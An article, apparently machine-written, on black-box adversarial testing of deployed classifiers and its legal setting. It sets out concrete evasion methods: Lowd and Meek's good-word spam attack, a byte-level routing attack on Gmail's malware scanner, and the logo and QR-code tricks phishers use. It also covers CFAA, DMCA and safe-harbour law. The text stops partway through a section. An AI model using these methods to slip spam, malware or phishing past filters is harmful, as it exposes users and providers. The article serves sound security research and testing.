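# Testing deployed machine-learning classifiers by black-box attack: methods and ethics

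## What it means to test a live classifier from outside

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "malware" or "harmless". Mail providers run classifiers on incoming messages, and cloud companies rent out classifiers that name the objects in a photograph. A black-box test attacks a live classifier through the same access that any customer has. The tester sends inputs, reads what comes back, and looks for an input that the classifier mislabels. The deployed system is the whole product, which usually includes preprocessing, other filters, rules, account limits and human reviewers as well as the classifier.

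Most classifiers compute a score for each class, then use the scores to select one class as the label. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a paper on adjusting models that customers can reach only through an interface, distinguishes three levels of output: the raw scores (called logits), the probabilities calculated from them with a standard formula, and the label alone. It reports that most commercial interfaces return probabilities but hide the logits, which makes the model harder to steal. This probably overstates how much interfaces return in general. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note that image services often return scores for only the top few classes, and that many other AI services return only the label. An email filter usually returns nothing to the sender.

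### A toy spam filter

Suppose a spam filter keeps a weight wᵢ for each word i and adds up the weights of the words in a message x:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it does not.

The filter blocks the message when s(x) ≥ 3. Real filters have worked this way. In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, is equivalent to a list of weights and a threshold. A word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so a word with a weight of −0.6 is about 1.8 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam.

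Suppose a message contains eight suspicious words that weigh 0.5 each. The sum is 4, and the filter blocks the message. The sender then adds two harmless words, "agenda" and "minutes", which weigh −0.6 each. The sum falls to 2.8, and the message passes. It is now an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier err without changing the property that matters. Here that property is the sales pitch, which a reader can still follow. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's answer changes, here the line where the sum reaches 3.

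Perturbation size is the distance between the altered input and the original. If the altered input is x′ = x + δ, a tester can count the nonzero entries of δ (two words, in the example), take its ordinary length, or take its largest entry. Panebianco and colleagues used the largest entry, with a limit of 0.1 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Keeping the perturbation small helps an image look the same to a human. That reason doesn't apply to malware, because a file with 1,000 changed bytes is still malware if it still does its damage, as Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They still count changed bytes, to measure how hard the attack is and to compare defences.

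How much a tester learns from the toy filter depends on what it returns.

| Message sent | Reply, if the filter returns the sum | Reply, if it returns only the label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight suspicious words | 4.0 | blocked |
| The same, plus "weather" (weight 0) | 4.0 | blocked |
| The same, plus "agenda" | 3.4 | blocked |
| The same, plus "agenda" and "minutes" | 2.8 | passed |

If the tester can see the sum, each query (one input and the answer it returns) measures one weight. After the third row, the tester knows that "agenda" lowers the sum by 0.6 and that one more word like it will get the message past the filter. A probability would be nearly as useful. If the sum is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, the four replies become 98.2%, 98.2%, 96.8% and 94.3%, and the filter blocks at 95.3%.

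An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell the first three rows apart. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate words each have a weight of −0.6 and the rest have a weight of zero. Adding any one word never changes the label, and only 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs get the message through, about one in 11,000. Lowd and Meek write that an attacker whose message is always blocked "learns very little".

Lowd and Meek get around this by starting close to the decision boundary. The tester takes a message that passes and changes it into the spam message one word at a time, querying the filter after each change, until the message is blocked. On the toy filter, five suspicious words add up to 2.5 and pass, and the sixth brings the sum to 3.0. The tester then adds candidate words to this barely blocked message, one at a time. Any word with a negative weight now gets the message through, so about one query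 in a hundred finds a good word, the same rate as when the tester can see the sum. The tester still can't tell how large the weight is, because −0.6 and −0.01 both produce "passed". Lowd and Meek's second procedure ranks good words by testing them against bad ones, but it needs more queries.

They tried both kinds of guessing on two filters they had trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Without feedback, an attacker had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. With test queries, 30 words were enough. These were laboratory filters, so the figures describe the method and not Hotmail's defences at the time.

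### Access, and two families of attack

The tester in this example has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, code or training data. A tester with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. For the toy filter, that tester could read the list of weights and pick the two most negative words without sending any queries. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to measure a system against the worst possible adversary. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. There are many cases in between, such as a tester who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

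Black-box attacks fall into two families. In the first, the tester builds or borrows a substitute model, uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples on it, and sends them to the target, hoping they transfer, meaning that they fool the target too. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used Inception-v3, an older image model, to alter 60 images, then tried them on Baidu Cloud's commercial recognition service. In the second family, the tester queries the target repeatedly and learns from its answers, as in Lowd and Meek's attack. A score-based attack uses the confidence values that the system returns, while a label-only attack (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label") uses only the final decision. Panebianco and colleagues combine the two families by using a local model to map the important regions of an image and then concentrating their queries to the target on those regions.

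### How it differs from other tests

An accuracy test measures how often a classifier errs on inputs that nobody chose in order to fool it, so good accuracy is little evidence that the classifier will withstand an attack. In Lowd and Meek's comparison of two spam filters, a maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression on words) missed 31% less spam than a naive Bayes filter at the same rate of false alarms. But its single best "good word" carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, against 13% for naive Bayes. A spammer who knew the weights would therefore need at least eight words to get that message past naive Bayes, and perhaps only two to get it past the maximum-entropy filter. For spammers who had to guess from public word lists, however, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat. Which filter is safer depends on what the attacker knows, which an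 accuracy test does not measure.

A security test of the software around a classifier looks for programming faults. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2004 paper by Wittel and Wu, mentions one in a component of Symantec's Norton AntiSpam. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. A programmer can fix this without changing the classifier. The toy filter has no such fault. Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes, a filter of the period, by padding it with common English words. They remarked that the program was doing exactly what its designers intended, which was to accept messages with many good features and few bad ones. NIST makes the same distinction and leaves attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

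An adversarial test uses the same techniques as a malicious attack and can send identical queries. The two differ in whether the tester has permission, who bears the risk, and what happens to the finding. Nasr and colleagues got Gmail's permission before testing its malware detection, sent malware only to themselves, and then worked with Google's engineers on a defence that Google has since put into production.

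### From spam filters to prediction services

John Graham-Cumming of POPFile, a project that made a statistical spam filter, gave one of the first demonstrations against a working filter. He presented two attacks on it at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, and *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports the results. In one attack, he padded a short spam message with random words and received no feedback, and 0.04% of the messages got through. In the other, each message contained a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message, so he could tell which messages had arrived. He trained a second statistical filter on the outcomes. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the filter.

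The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled readers of a Python mailing list that February. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, explained that a personal filter learns the vocabulary of one person's mail, so an attacker has to deduce which words are innocent for that person. He guessed that Graham-Cumming might have been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Another subscriber suggested skipping the 10,000 messages and collecting words from the target's public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in the same thread that he had tried this too, and that it was less effective but practical. Around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address counted as purely legitimate. The thread had therefore discussed both preparing in advance and learning from the target's answers, though nobody had yet built a substitute for a commercial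 model.

Graham-Cumming himself judged that the feedback attack worked but was impractical. Turning off remote images defeats it. Wittel and Wu agreed that it took too much effort for one victim, but thought it might be worthwhile against a large group of people who share a single filter. A commercial prediction service is similar because many customers query the same model. It also answers every query by design, so the attacker doesn't need a web bug. Attack methods had meanwhile become stronger. NIST credits two groups, working independently in 2013, with using gradients to make adversarial examples, one of them against neural networks that classify images. The first attacks on commercial services followed in 2016 and 2017. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used a substitute model to attack a classifier hosted by MetaMind. In 2017, labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world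 AI* described an attack that made Google Cloud Vision return a class the attackers had chosen, using only the partial list of scores the service provided.

### Why test the live system

A company that owns a classifier can attack its own copy in the laboratory, with white-box access and no query limits. This is cheaper than testing the live system and better for finding the model's worst case. But the copy lacks the rest of the product, which can make an attack either more or less likely to succeed.

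Other parts of the system around a classifier can spoil an attack. Image services often compress uploads, which removes fine detail, including the kind that fools a classifier. Panebianco and colleagues measured this effect with four attacks, counting an adversarial example as a survivor if JPEG compression lowered its confidence by less than 0.05. By that strict standard, between 1% and 19% survived, depending on the attack. Their target was a laboratory model standing in for a remote service, so the experiment isolates compression from other defenses a provider might run, such as a check for suspicious patterns of queries. People can also be part of the system. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the inputs it is unsure about to security analysts, and a test of the model alone would not measure what the analysts catch.

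Other parts of the system can let an attacker in, and Gmail is the best example on record. Its malware detection first scans a file for known signatures. Then one or more classifiers, including a neural network called Magika, identify the file type and send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. Google has published Magika with its parameters, so Nasr and colleagues could attack that component with white-box access. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika on its own in 90% of cases. They then had to send samples through Gmail and compare its behaviour to find out whether it used the published version. They also worked with Gmail's researchers to test whether the whole pipeline would deliver a misrouted file. It did, but this was a proof of concept, and they did not measure how often it would work. A laboratory test of the PDF scanner, however thorough,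 would have missed this attack, because the malicious PDF never reaches that scanner.

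## Permission, terms of service and the law

Without Google's agreement, Nasr and colleagues would have risked a suspended account, a lawsuit or a criminal charge for sending malware through Gmail. The likelihood of each depends mostly on who authorised the test and whether the tester got past a technical barrier. Good intentions also reduce the risk, but mainly the risk of prosecution in the United States.

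### Four routes to permission

A written agreement with the provider, signed before the first query, protects a tester best. It can authorise tests that few public programmes would accept, such as those involving live malware, heavy traffic, or inputs that a human reviewer will see. Some providers commission such tests. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside testers. OpenAI vets the applicants and assigns the jobs at its own discretion, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. The drawback is that the provider chooses both the testers and what they test. An agreement covers only what the signatory controls. A shop that rents its image classifier from a cloud company can authorise attacks on its own website but can't consent on the cloud company's behalf.

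Through a bounty programme, a provider gives standing permission to test listed systems under published rules, and usually pays for valid reports. GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its programme's rules, and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. Testers have to check that the scope includes attacks on the classifier, because often it doesn't. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that AI companies' protections for researchers were tightly limited to traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. A programme with those limits doesn't cover adversarial examples, even if it lists the system they target.

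A general safe harbour is a commitment not to sue, prosecute or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Its weak point is who decides what good faith means. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, instead recommends in its *Safe Harbor* guidelines that neither the company nor the researcher should decide alone, and that the company should not withdraw protection after the fact.

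The last option is to test without consent, which leaves the tester with only the protection the law gives everyone. In the United States, that protection is better than it was ten years ago.

### What the scope document fixes

A permission such as "You may test our photo filter" is inadequate because it leaves the volume, content and timing of the tests unclear to both sides. The table lists what a scope document must specify, with made-up entries for a test of a photo-moderation service.

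| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | The public upload interface and the filter behind it; no administrator pages, no suppliers' systems |
| Accounts | Two test accounts in the tester's real name; the provider will not suspend them |
| Dates | 2 to 13 March, 09:00 to 17:00 London time |
| Query ceiling | 5,000 images in total, at most one per second, counting failed uploads |
| Permitted content | Altered photographs of household objects; no real people, nothing illegal to possess |
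| Stop conditions | Any sight of another customer's data, rising error rates, or a request from either contact |
| Contacts | One named person on each side, on call during test hours, with authority to halt the test |
| Reporting | A written report to the security team within five days of a finding; publication after an agreed period |

Two of these entries need particular thought. If the provider exempts the test accounts from suspension, the test no longer measures the account limits. A tester who wants to measure those limits should ask for ordinary accounts and a promise to restore any that are suspended. The entry on content should also state whether the provider trains its classifier on customers' uploads. If it does, 5,000 deliberately misleading images could degrade the next version, and the test's legal position changes, as the next part explains.

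### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984. It creates crimes and also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue. The first relevant provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The second covers a person who knowingly sends a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

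Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Four of them, covering states including Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts, accepted that a user could do so by breaking a policy or the terms of service. Three others, covering states including New York and California, said a user did so only by getting around a technical barrier. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applies both readings to eight kinds of attack on an imaginary paid image-recognition service with terms modelled on Google's.

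| Attack | Access violation, narrow reading | Access violation, broad reading | Damage violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (sending adversarial examples) | No | No | No |
| Model stealing (copying the model from its answers) | No | Possible | No |
| Model inversion (recovering private features) | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | No | Possible | No |
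| Reprogramming (making the model do another job) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning (corrupting the training data) | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model on its way to users | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting faults in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an evasion attack, the attacker submits an altered image through the same interface as every other customer, and the only result is a wrong answer. The attacker doesn't bypass a login or change any files on the provider's side. Model stealing is slightly riskier legally under the broad reading because a court might treat it as reverse engineering, which the assumed terms prohibited. Poisoning is riskier still because the attacker's inputs change how the system behaves for other people.

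These are lawyers' predictions, and some are better supported than others. Evasion gets a "no" under the broad reading only because the assumed terms, which banned reverse engineering, disruption, copying and misrepresentation, had no clause against testing. With such a clause, the same reasoning would lead to at least a "possible". The "yes" for reprogramming is also hard to reconcile with the "no" for evasion. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' example of reprogramming, researchers used special queries to make an image classifier count squares. Neither this nor evasion changes the model's parameters, so it isn't obvious why only reprogramming would impair the system's integrity.

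Two of the same researchers were less reassuring in an earlier paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018). They and their colleagues considered an attacker who alters a cheque so that a bank's image-recognition system reads a higher value. They thought prosecutors could describe the image as transmitted code and the bank's lost money as damage. The 2020 analysis is closer to the statute's definition of damage, which concerns impaired data and systems. Even so, an attacker who profits from a classifier's error, as in the cheque example, has probably committed fraud whether or not the CFAA applies.

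### What Van Buren changed

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to look up a record in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Entering a permitted part for a bad reason does not count.

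As Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted, the ruling was narrow, so the table's broad column is now mostly obsolete. For attacks that only send queries, only the damage column still matters. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits or whether a contract can too. A provider could therefore still argue in a civil suit that its terms put an area completely off limits. That argument is awkward for a provider that sells every customer access to the interface the tester used.

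The Department of Justice then brought its charging policy into line in May 2022, according to the law firm Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*. Under the policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding access solely for breaking the terms of a public web service. The charge requires that computer code or configuration divide the system into areas and that the defendant knowingly entered a forbidden one. Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research, which excludes looking for flaws in order to extort the owner. Such research means access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make such systems or their users safer.

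The policy is a real improvement for testers, but it creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. It also has no effect on civil suits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. If a tester receives and understands an unambiguous demand from the provider to stop, the Department will treat any later access as unauthorised.

In 2026 the main doubt is how much AI research the policy covers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had earlier pressed the Department for guidance on AI. The doubt probably comes from the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability". A malware scanner's failure to detect a malicious PDF easily fits that description. A photo service's mislabelling of a cat fits less well, unless somebody relies on the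 label for security, and a chatbot's biased answers may not fit at all.

### Breach of contract

Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract even when it is not a crime. The provider can close the account, and it can sue for its losses in state court for breach of contract or interference with its business. Losing the account is the more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. One of them, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, was suspended repeatedly without warning. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

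Lawsuits against testers seem to be rarer, but companies do threaten to sue. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that part of the case should fail because the newspaper's experiments on its model amounted to hacking.

Siva Kumar and colleagues think broad terms are bad for security. Most users never read them and criminals ignore them, so they deter only researchers, who do read them. This is a good argument against making a breach of the terms a crime, but a weaker one against the terms themselves, because a provider also needs clear grounds for closing the accounts of real attackers.

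### Copyright and fraud

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security research already has an exemption. AI researchers wanted another for work on bias and other problems of trustworthiness that might not count as security.

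In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the researchers' exemption on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter. According to Levy, in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, Perlmutter reasoned that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms and had little to do with copyright law, so an exemption would not help them. The ruling still helped testers. Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers* reports that prompt injection (hiding instructions in a language model's input), getting around rate limits, and registering again after a ban do not violate the DMCA. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had asked for that confirmation several times, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming From the Copyright Office*.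 Rate limits and bans are the obstacles black-box testers meet most often, so copyright law is now a fairly small worry for query-based attacks. The same acts can still break a contract or, after a clear ban, violate the CFAA.

The next round is under way. In April 2026 GitHub was asking developers which issues to raise in it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Petitions were due in August. The Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* shows that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review, so the security research exemption should be renewed. Comments on the proposed new exemptions are open until 22 March 2027, and renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October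 2030. AI research is therefore unlikely to get its own exemption before October 2027, and it may not get one then.

Fraud law gets less attention but may pose a greater risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a planned study of commercial age checks in which participants would wear simple disguises and present various identity cards. The researchers carefully designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, but their legal advisers told them that the obstacle was anti-fraud law rather than the CFAA, partly because the study would use government identity documents. Black-box tests often involve some deception, such as a false name on an account, a borrowed phone number or a disguised location. Most of this deception is avoidable, and testers who use their real name and their own payment card remove most of the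 risk with only a small loss of realism.

### The UK and the EU

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 made it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament included no specific defence for security research, and the campaign to reform the Act centres on adding one. Until such a defence is in force, testers depend on the owner's consent. Some owners give it publicly. For example, HackerOne lists the Ministry of Defence among the organisations that offer researchers a safe harbour.

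The EU's AI Act places duties on providers. Makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must give the EU a detailed description of their adversarial testing, whether their own staff or outsiders carry it out. A separate rule requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against adversarial examples. Both rules give companies a reason to hire testers, but they don't give uninvited testers permission to attack anything. An ordinary spam filter will often fall outside both rules.

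### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues made their proposal in March 2024, in response to the suspensions described above. They also report that researchers chose milder problems to study, or shared findings only with friends, because they didn't know how a company would react. This evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among the 23 authors and their colleagues, and, as they point out, it leaves out everyone whom the risk had already put off.

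A proposed safe harbour for researchers asks companies for two commitments, one legal and one technical. In the legal commitment, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, to treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, to make no DMCA claim, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. It also promises to confirm a researcher's good faith if somebody else sues. In the technical commitment, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to review research proposals promptly and independently, to offer an appeal after a suspension, and to restore accounts it closed by mistake. Researchers must stay within scope, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed time (usually 90 days), and avoid disrupting the service. If they find other people's data, they must stop, report it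 and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues describe the legal commitment as protection from civil claims only, since a company can't bind a prosecutor. In practice it should also help with criminal law, because a charge of unauthorised access is hard to bring when the computer's owner has authorised the access in writing. The commitment would not help with content that is illegal to create no matter who asks for it, such as some kinds of generated images.

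Providers have reason to be careful, because a researcher's queries look like an attacker's and an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on how the person behaved, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. This suits lawsuits, which come after the event, better than account suspensions, because a company that sees an attack in progress has to act before anyone can review it. For accounts, they therefore suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance, issue them special access keys and answer for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for Meta's social media data. The risk is that companies would choose friendly partners and leave out their critics.

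Authorising research in advance can also benefit providers. Because many privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, it may make it easier for a company to show that a tester's access wasn't a data breach it has to report, as HackerOne notes.

Adoption has been slow. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the limits were unclear. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major foundation-model developer that offered comprehensive protection. The largest step since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research, open to all its customers. Customers that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers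 whom third parties sue over authorised work.

The HackerOne terms cover only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, and adopting them does not add any system to a programme's scope. The listed commitments do not include keeping a researcher's account open, so the terms deliver more of the legal half of the 2024 proposal than of the technical half. The announcement identified no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers do not necessarily adopt the terms. HackerOne puts a badge on the page of each programme that has adopted them, so a tester can check there.

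### A worked case

Suppose a researcher pays for an account with a commercial vision service whose terms forbid automated probing. She writes a script that sends 5,000 altered photographs through the ordinary interface, one per second, and records the returned labels. She uses her real name, owns the photographs, and wants to publish the error rate. The table gives the likely position under US law for this case and some variations.

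| What she does | Crime? | Breach of contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the altered images on her own computer | No | No |
| Uploads ten of them by hand | No | Probably not, if the terms forbid only automated probing |
| Sends 5,000 by script from her own account | Unlikely | Yes |
| Trains a copy of the model on the answers | Unlikely | Yes, if the terms forbid reverse engineering |
| Continues after a clear written demand to stop | Possibly | Yes |
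| Returns under a false name after a ban | Possibly, as unauthorised access or fraud | Yes |
| Uses another customer's access key without permission | Probably | Yes |
| Deliberately floods the service until it fails | Probably | Yes |

The third row is the original case. Her account gives her access to the interface, no code blocks her from using it, and the service works as before for everyone else. Under the Department of Justice's policy, breaking a term of service isn't enough on its own to support a charge, though a prosecutor in Texas in 2019 would have had a better argument. The contract claim is straightforward, but the provider may struggle to show much loss, since she paid for every query. The realistic penalty is suspension of her account. If the provider trains on customers' uploads and she knows it, a prosecutor could then describe her images as poisoning, but that charge would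 be difficult without intent to cause damage.

In most cases, a researcher should ask the provider for permission before testing a classifier. But asking carries a risk that advice to researchers tends to omit. If the provider refuses in writing, prosecutors can use the refusal as evidence that she knew her access was unauthorised. Refusing to allow a test isn't quite the same as closing her account, but if she runs the test anyway, she is in a worse position than if she had never asked.

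## Choosing the attacker to imitate and the failure to look for

A tester who has permission must still decide whose attack to imitate. Someone who wants to get one rude picture past a filter for fun will give up sooner than a gang that makes its living from phishing, and will try different things first. Before the test, the tester therefore writes a threat model, a statement of what the imitated attacker wants, knows, can do and can afford.

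### What to write down

Research papers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, as *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) explains. For a live system, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget, and to add how much the attacker minds being caught. Testers can choose the strategy last, because it follows from the rest.

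The goal should be an event the attacker would care about, such as a sale or a stolen password. The entry on knowledge should be more specific than "black-box". Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that used the word for an attacker without even substitute data, and another that used it for an attacker with ready-made models for the same task. A description such as "has read the public rules and has had 20 posts removed" is much clearer. Access means the inputs the attacker can send, what comes back, and how soon.

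An attacker's budget includes money, accounts, queries, skill and working hours. Researchers tend to forget skill and working hours. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

A 2021 contest shows how much the choice of attacker to imitate can matter. Teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven classifiers without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries but submitted their last pages on the 42nd and final day. The third-placed contestant, who used 608 queries, worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of their time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the comparison exaggerates the difference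 in effort. Still, a criminal in a hurry would probably prefer the 608-query attack, or even the 9,982-query one, which seems to have been mostly automated.

Attackers differ even more in their tolerance of being caught than in their budgets. A spammer who loses a free account opens another, while a nurse caught snooping in patient records may lose their career. This tolerance determines how many flagged queries (queries that the system classes as bad) an attacker can risk.

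### A wrong label is not yet a successful attack

A model failure is a wrong label from the classifier, while a system failure is the outcome the attacker wanted, such as the file arriving in the inbox or the post staying up. A tester should define success as a system failure, because either can happen without the other.

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, including one at Meta, described Facebook's spam defences as having four layers. The first dealt with bots and scripts, the second with fake or stolen accounts, and the third with unusual behaviour such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examined content, using the sort of neural network that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose picture would fool the fourth layer still fails if the first layer blocks the script that posts it.

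A blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which layer was responsible. Another component chose the response, which might be a ban, a removal, a puzzle to solve or no immediate action. The same post could also get different responses at different times. A tester who sees no error message has therefore learned little. It is better to check from a second account whether the post is visible, and check again a day or two later.

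Google's phishing-page detector is a simpler case. A page has to get past two classifiers (Miao, 2023), so fooling one of them is only a model failure.

A system can also fail when its classifier is correct. In one attack that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, preprocessing turns the uploaded picture into a different one, which the classifier then labels correctly. An accuracy score for the classifier would show no error.

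In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) found many failures of this kind by developing attacks on deployed systems with millions of users. They had full access to these systems, mostly as researchers at Microsoft. The flaws often lay in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not fix them. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data it was not built for, and its odd behaviour could reveal how the system worked.

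They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even attackers who knew every parameter and software component. An attacker who can't risk a few visible failures is therefore a smaller threat than their knowledge would suggest. These findings come from one organisation's experience, but few other accounts come from people who could see the whole system.

### How attackers behave

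The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the paper's evidence, though that evidence is still useful. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the public AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are weak evidence because companies rarely publicise such incidents and may not notice them.

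Their better evidence came from a security company's phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the logos and layouts of known brands. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. Most of the others were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

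The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of them, blurred a logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Others stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or left the name out. Many pages combined several tricks, since the counts add up to 147. Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how any given page was made. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so the analysts would never have seen an optimised attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare.

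More recently, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*) studied five companies in the travel industry from January to October 2024. Employees reported suspicious messages that had got past every filter and reached their inboxes, and security experts confirmed 5,181 of them as malicious. Almost half (49.6%) contained no link or other web content for a link scanner to examine. A typical message of this kind was a plain-text note from a supposed supplier's billing department, demanding an urgent reply about an unpaid bill.

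The senders who did use links waited before sending them, probably because filters distrust new domains. The median phishing domain was about 24 days old when its message arrived. Most domains appeared in only one reported message, so a filter had little to learn from. Some senders put the link in a QR code so that the victim would open it on a personal phone, outside the company's defences. These attackers used no mathematics, but they had studied the whole system carefully. The data omit every message that also fooled the employees, so the most convincing attacks may be missing.

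Microsoft's testers reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Rudimentary methods fooled many vision models, and the paper recommends trying simple techniques first. It also recommends testing whole systems, because flaws found by testing a model alone may not carry over to the product. The paper describes what testers could do but draws partly on Apruzzese's paper for what criminals do, so it is only partly independent evidence.

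Attackers choose cheap methods because skilled work is expensive. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said in 2022 that the optimisation was "not the expensive part" of an attack. The expensive part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. If AI tools make that engineering cheaper, attackers' habits could change faster than the surveys are updated.

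### How much access outsiders have

A threat model also has to match what the system lets outsiders do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about one project each. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could send queries and see the outputs. In 25.1% they had no access to the data, the model or its outputs, and in 7.4% they could send inputs without seeing any result. A white-box attack needs both the model and the ability to send inputs, and only 4.1% gave outsiders both. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

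The survey also compared query limits with the smallest number of queries that each of 11 published black-box attacks needed.

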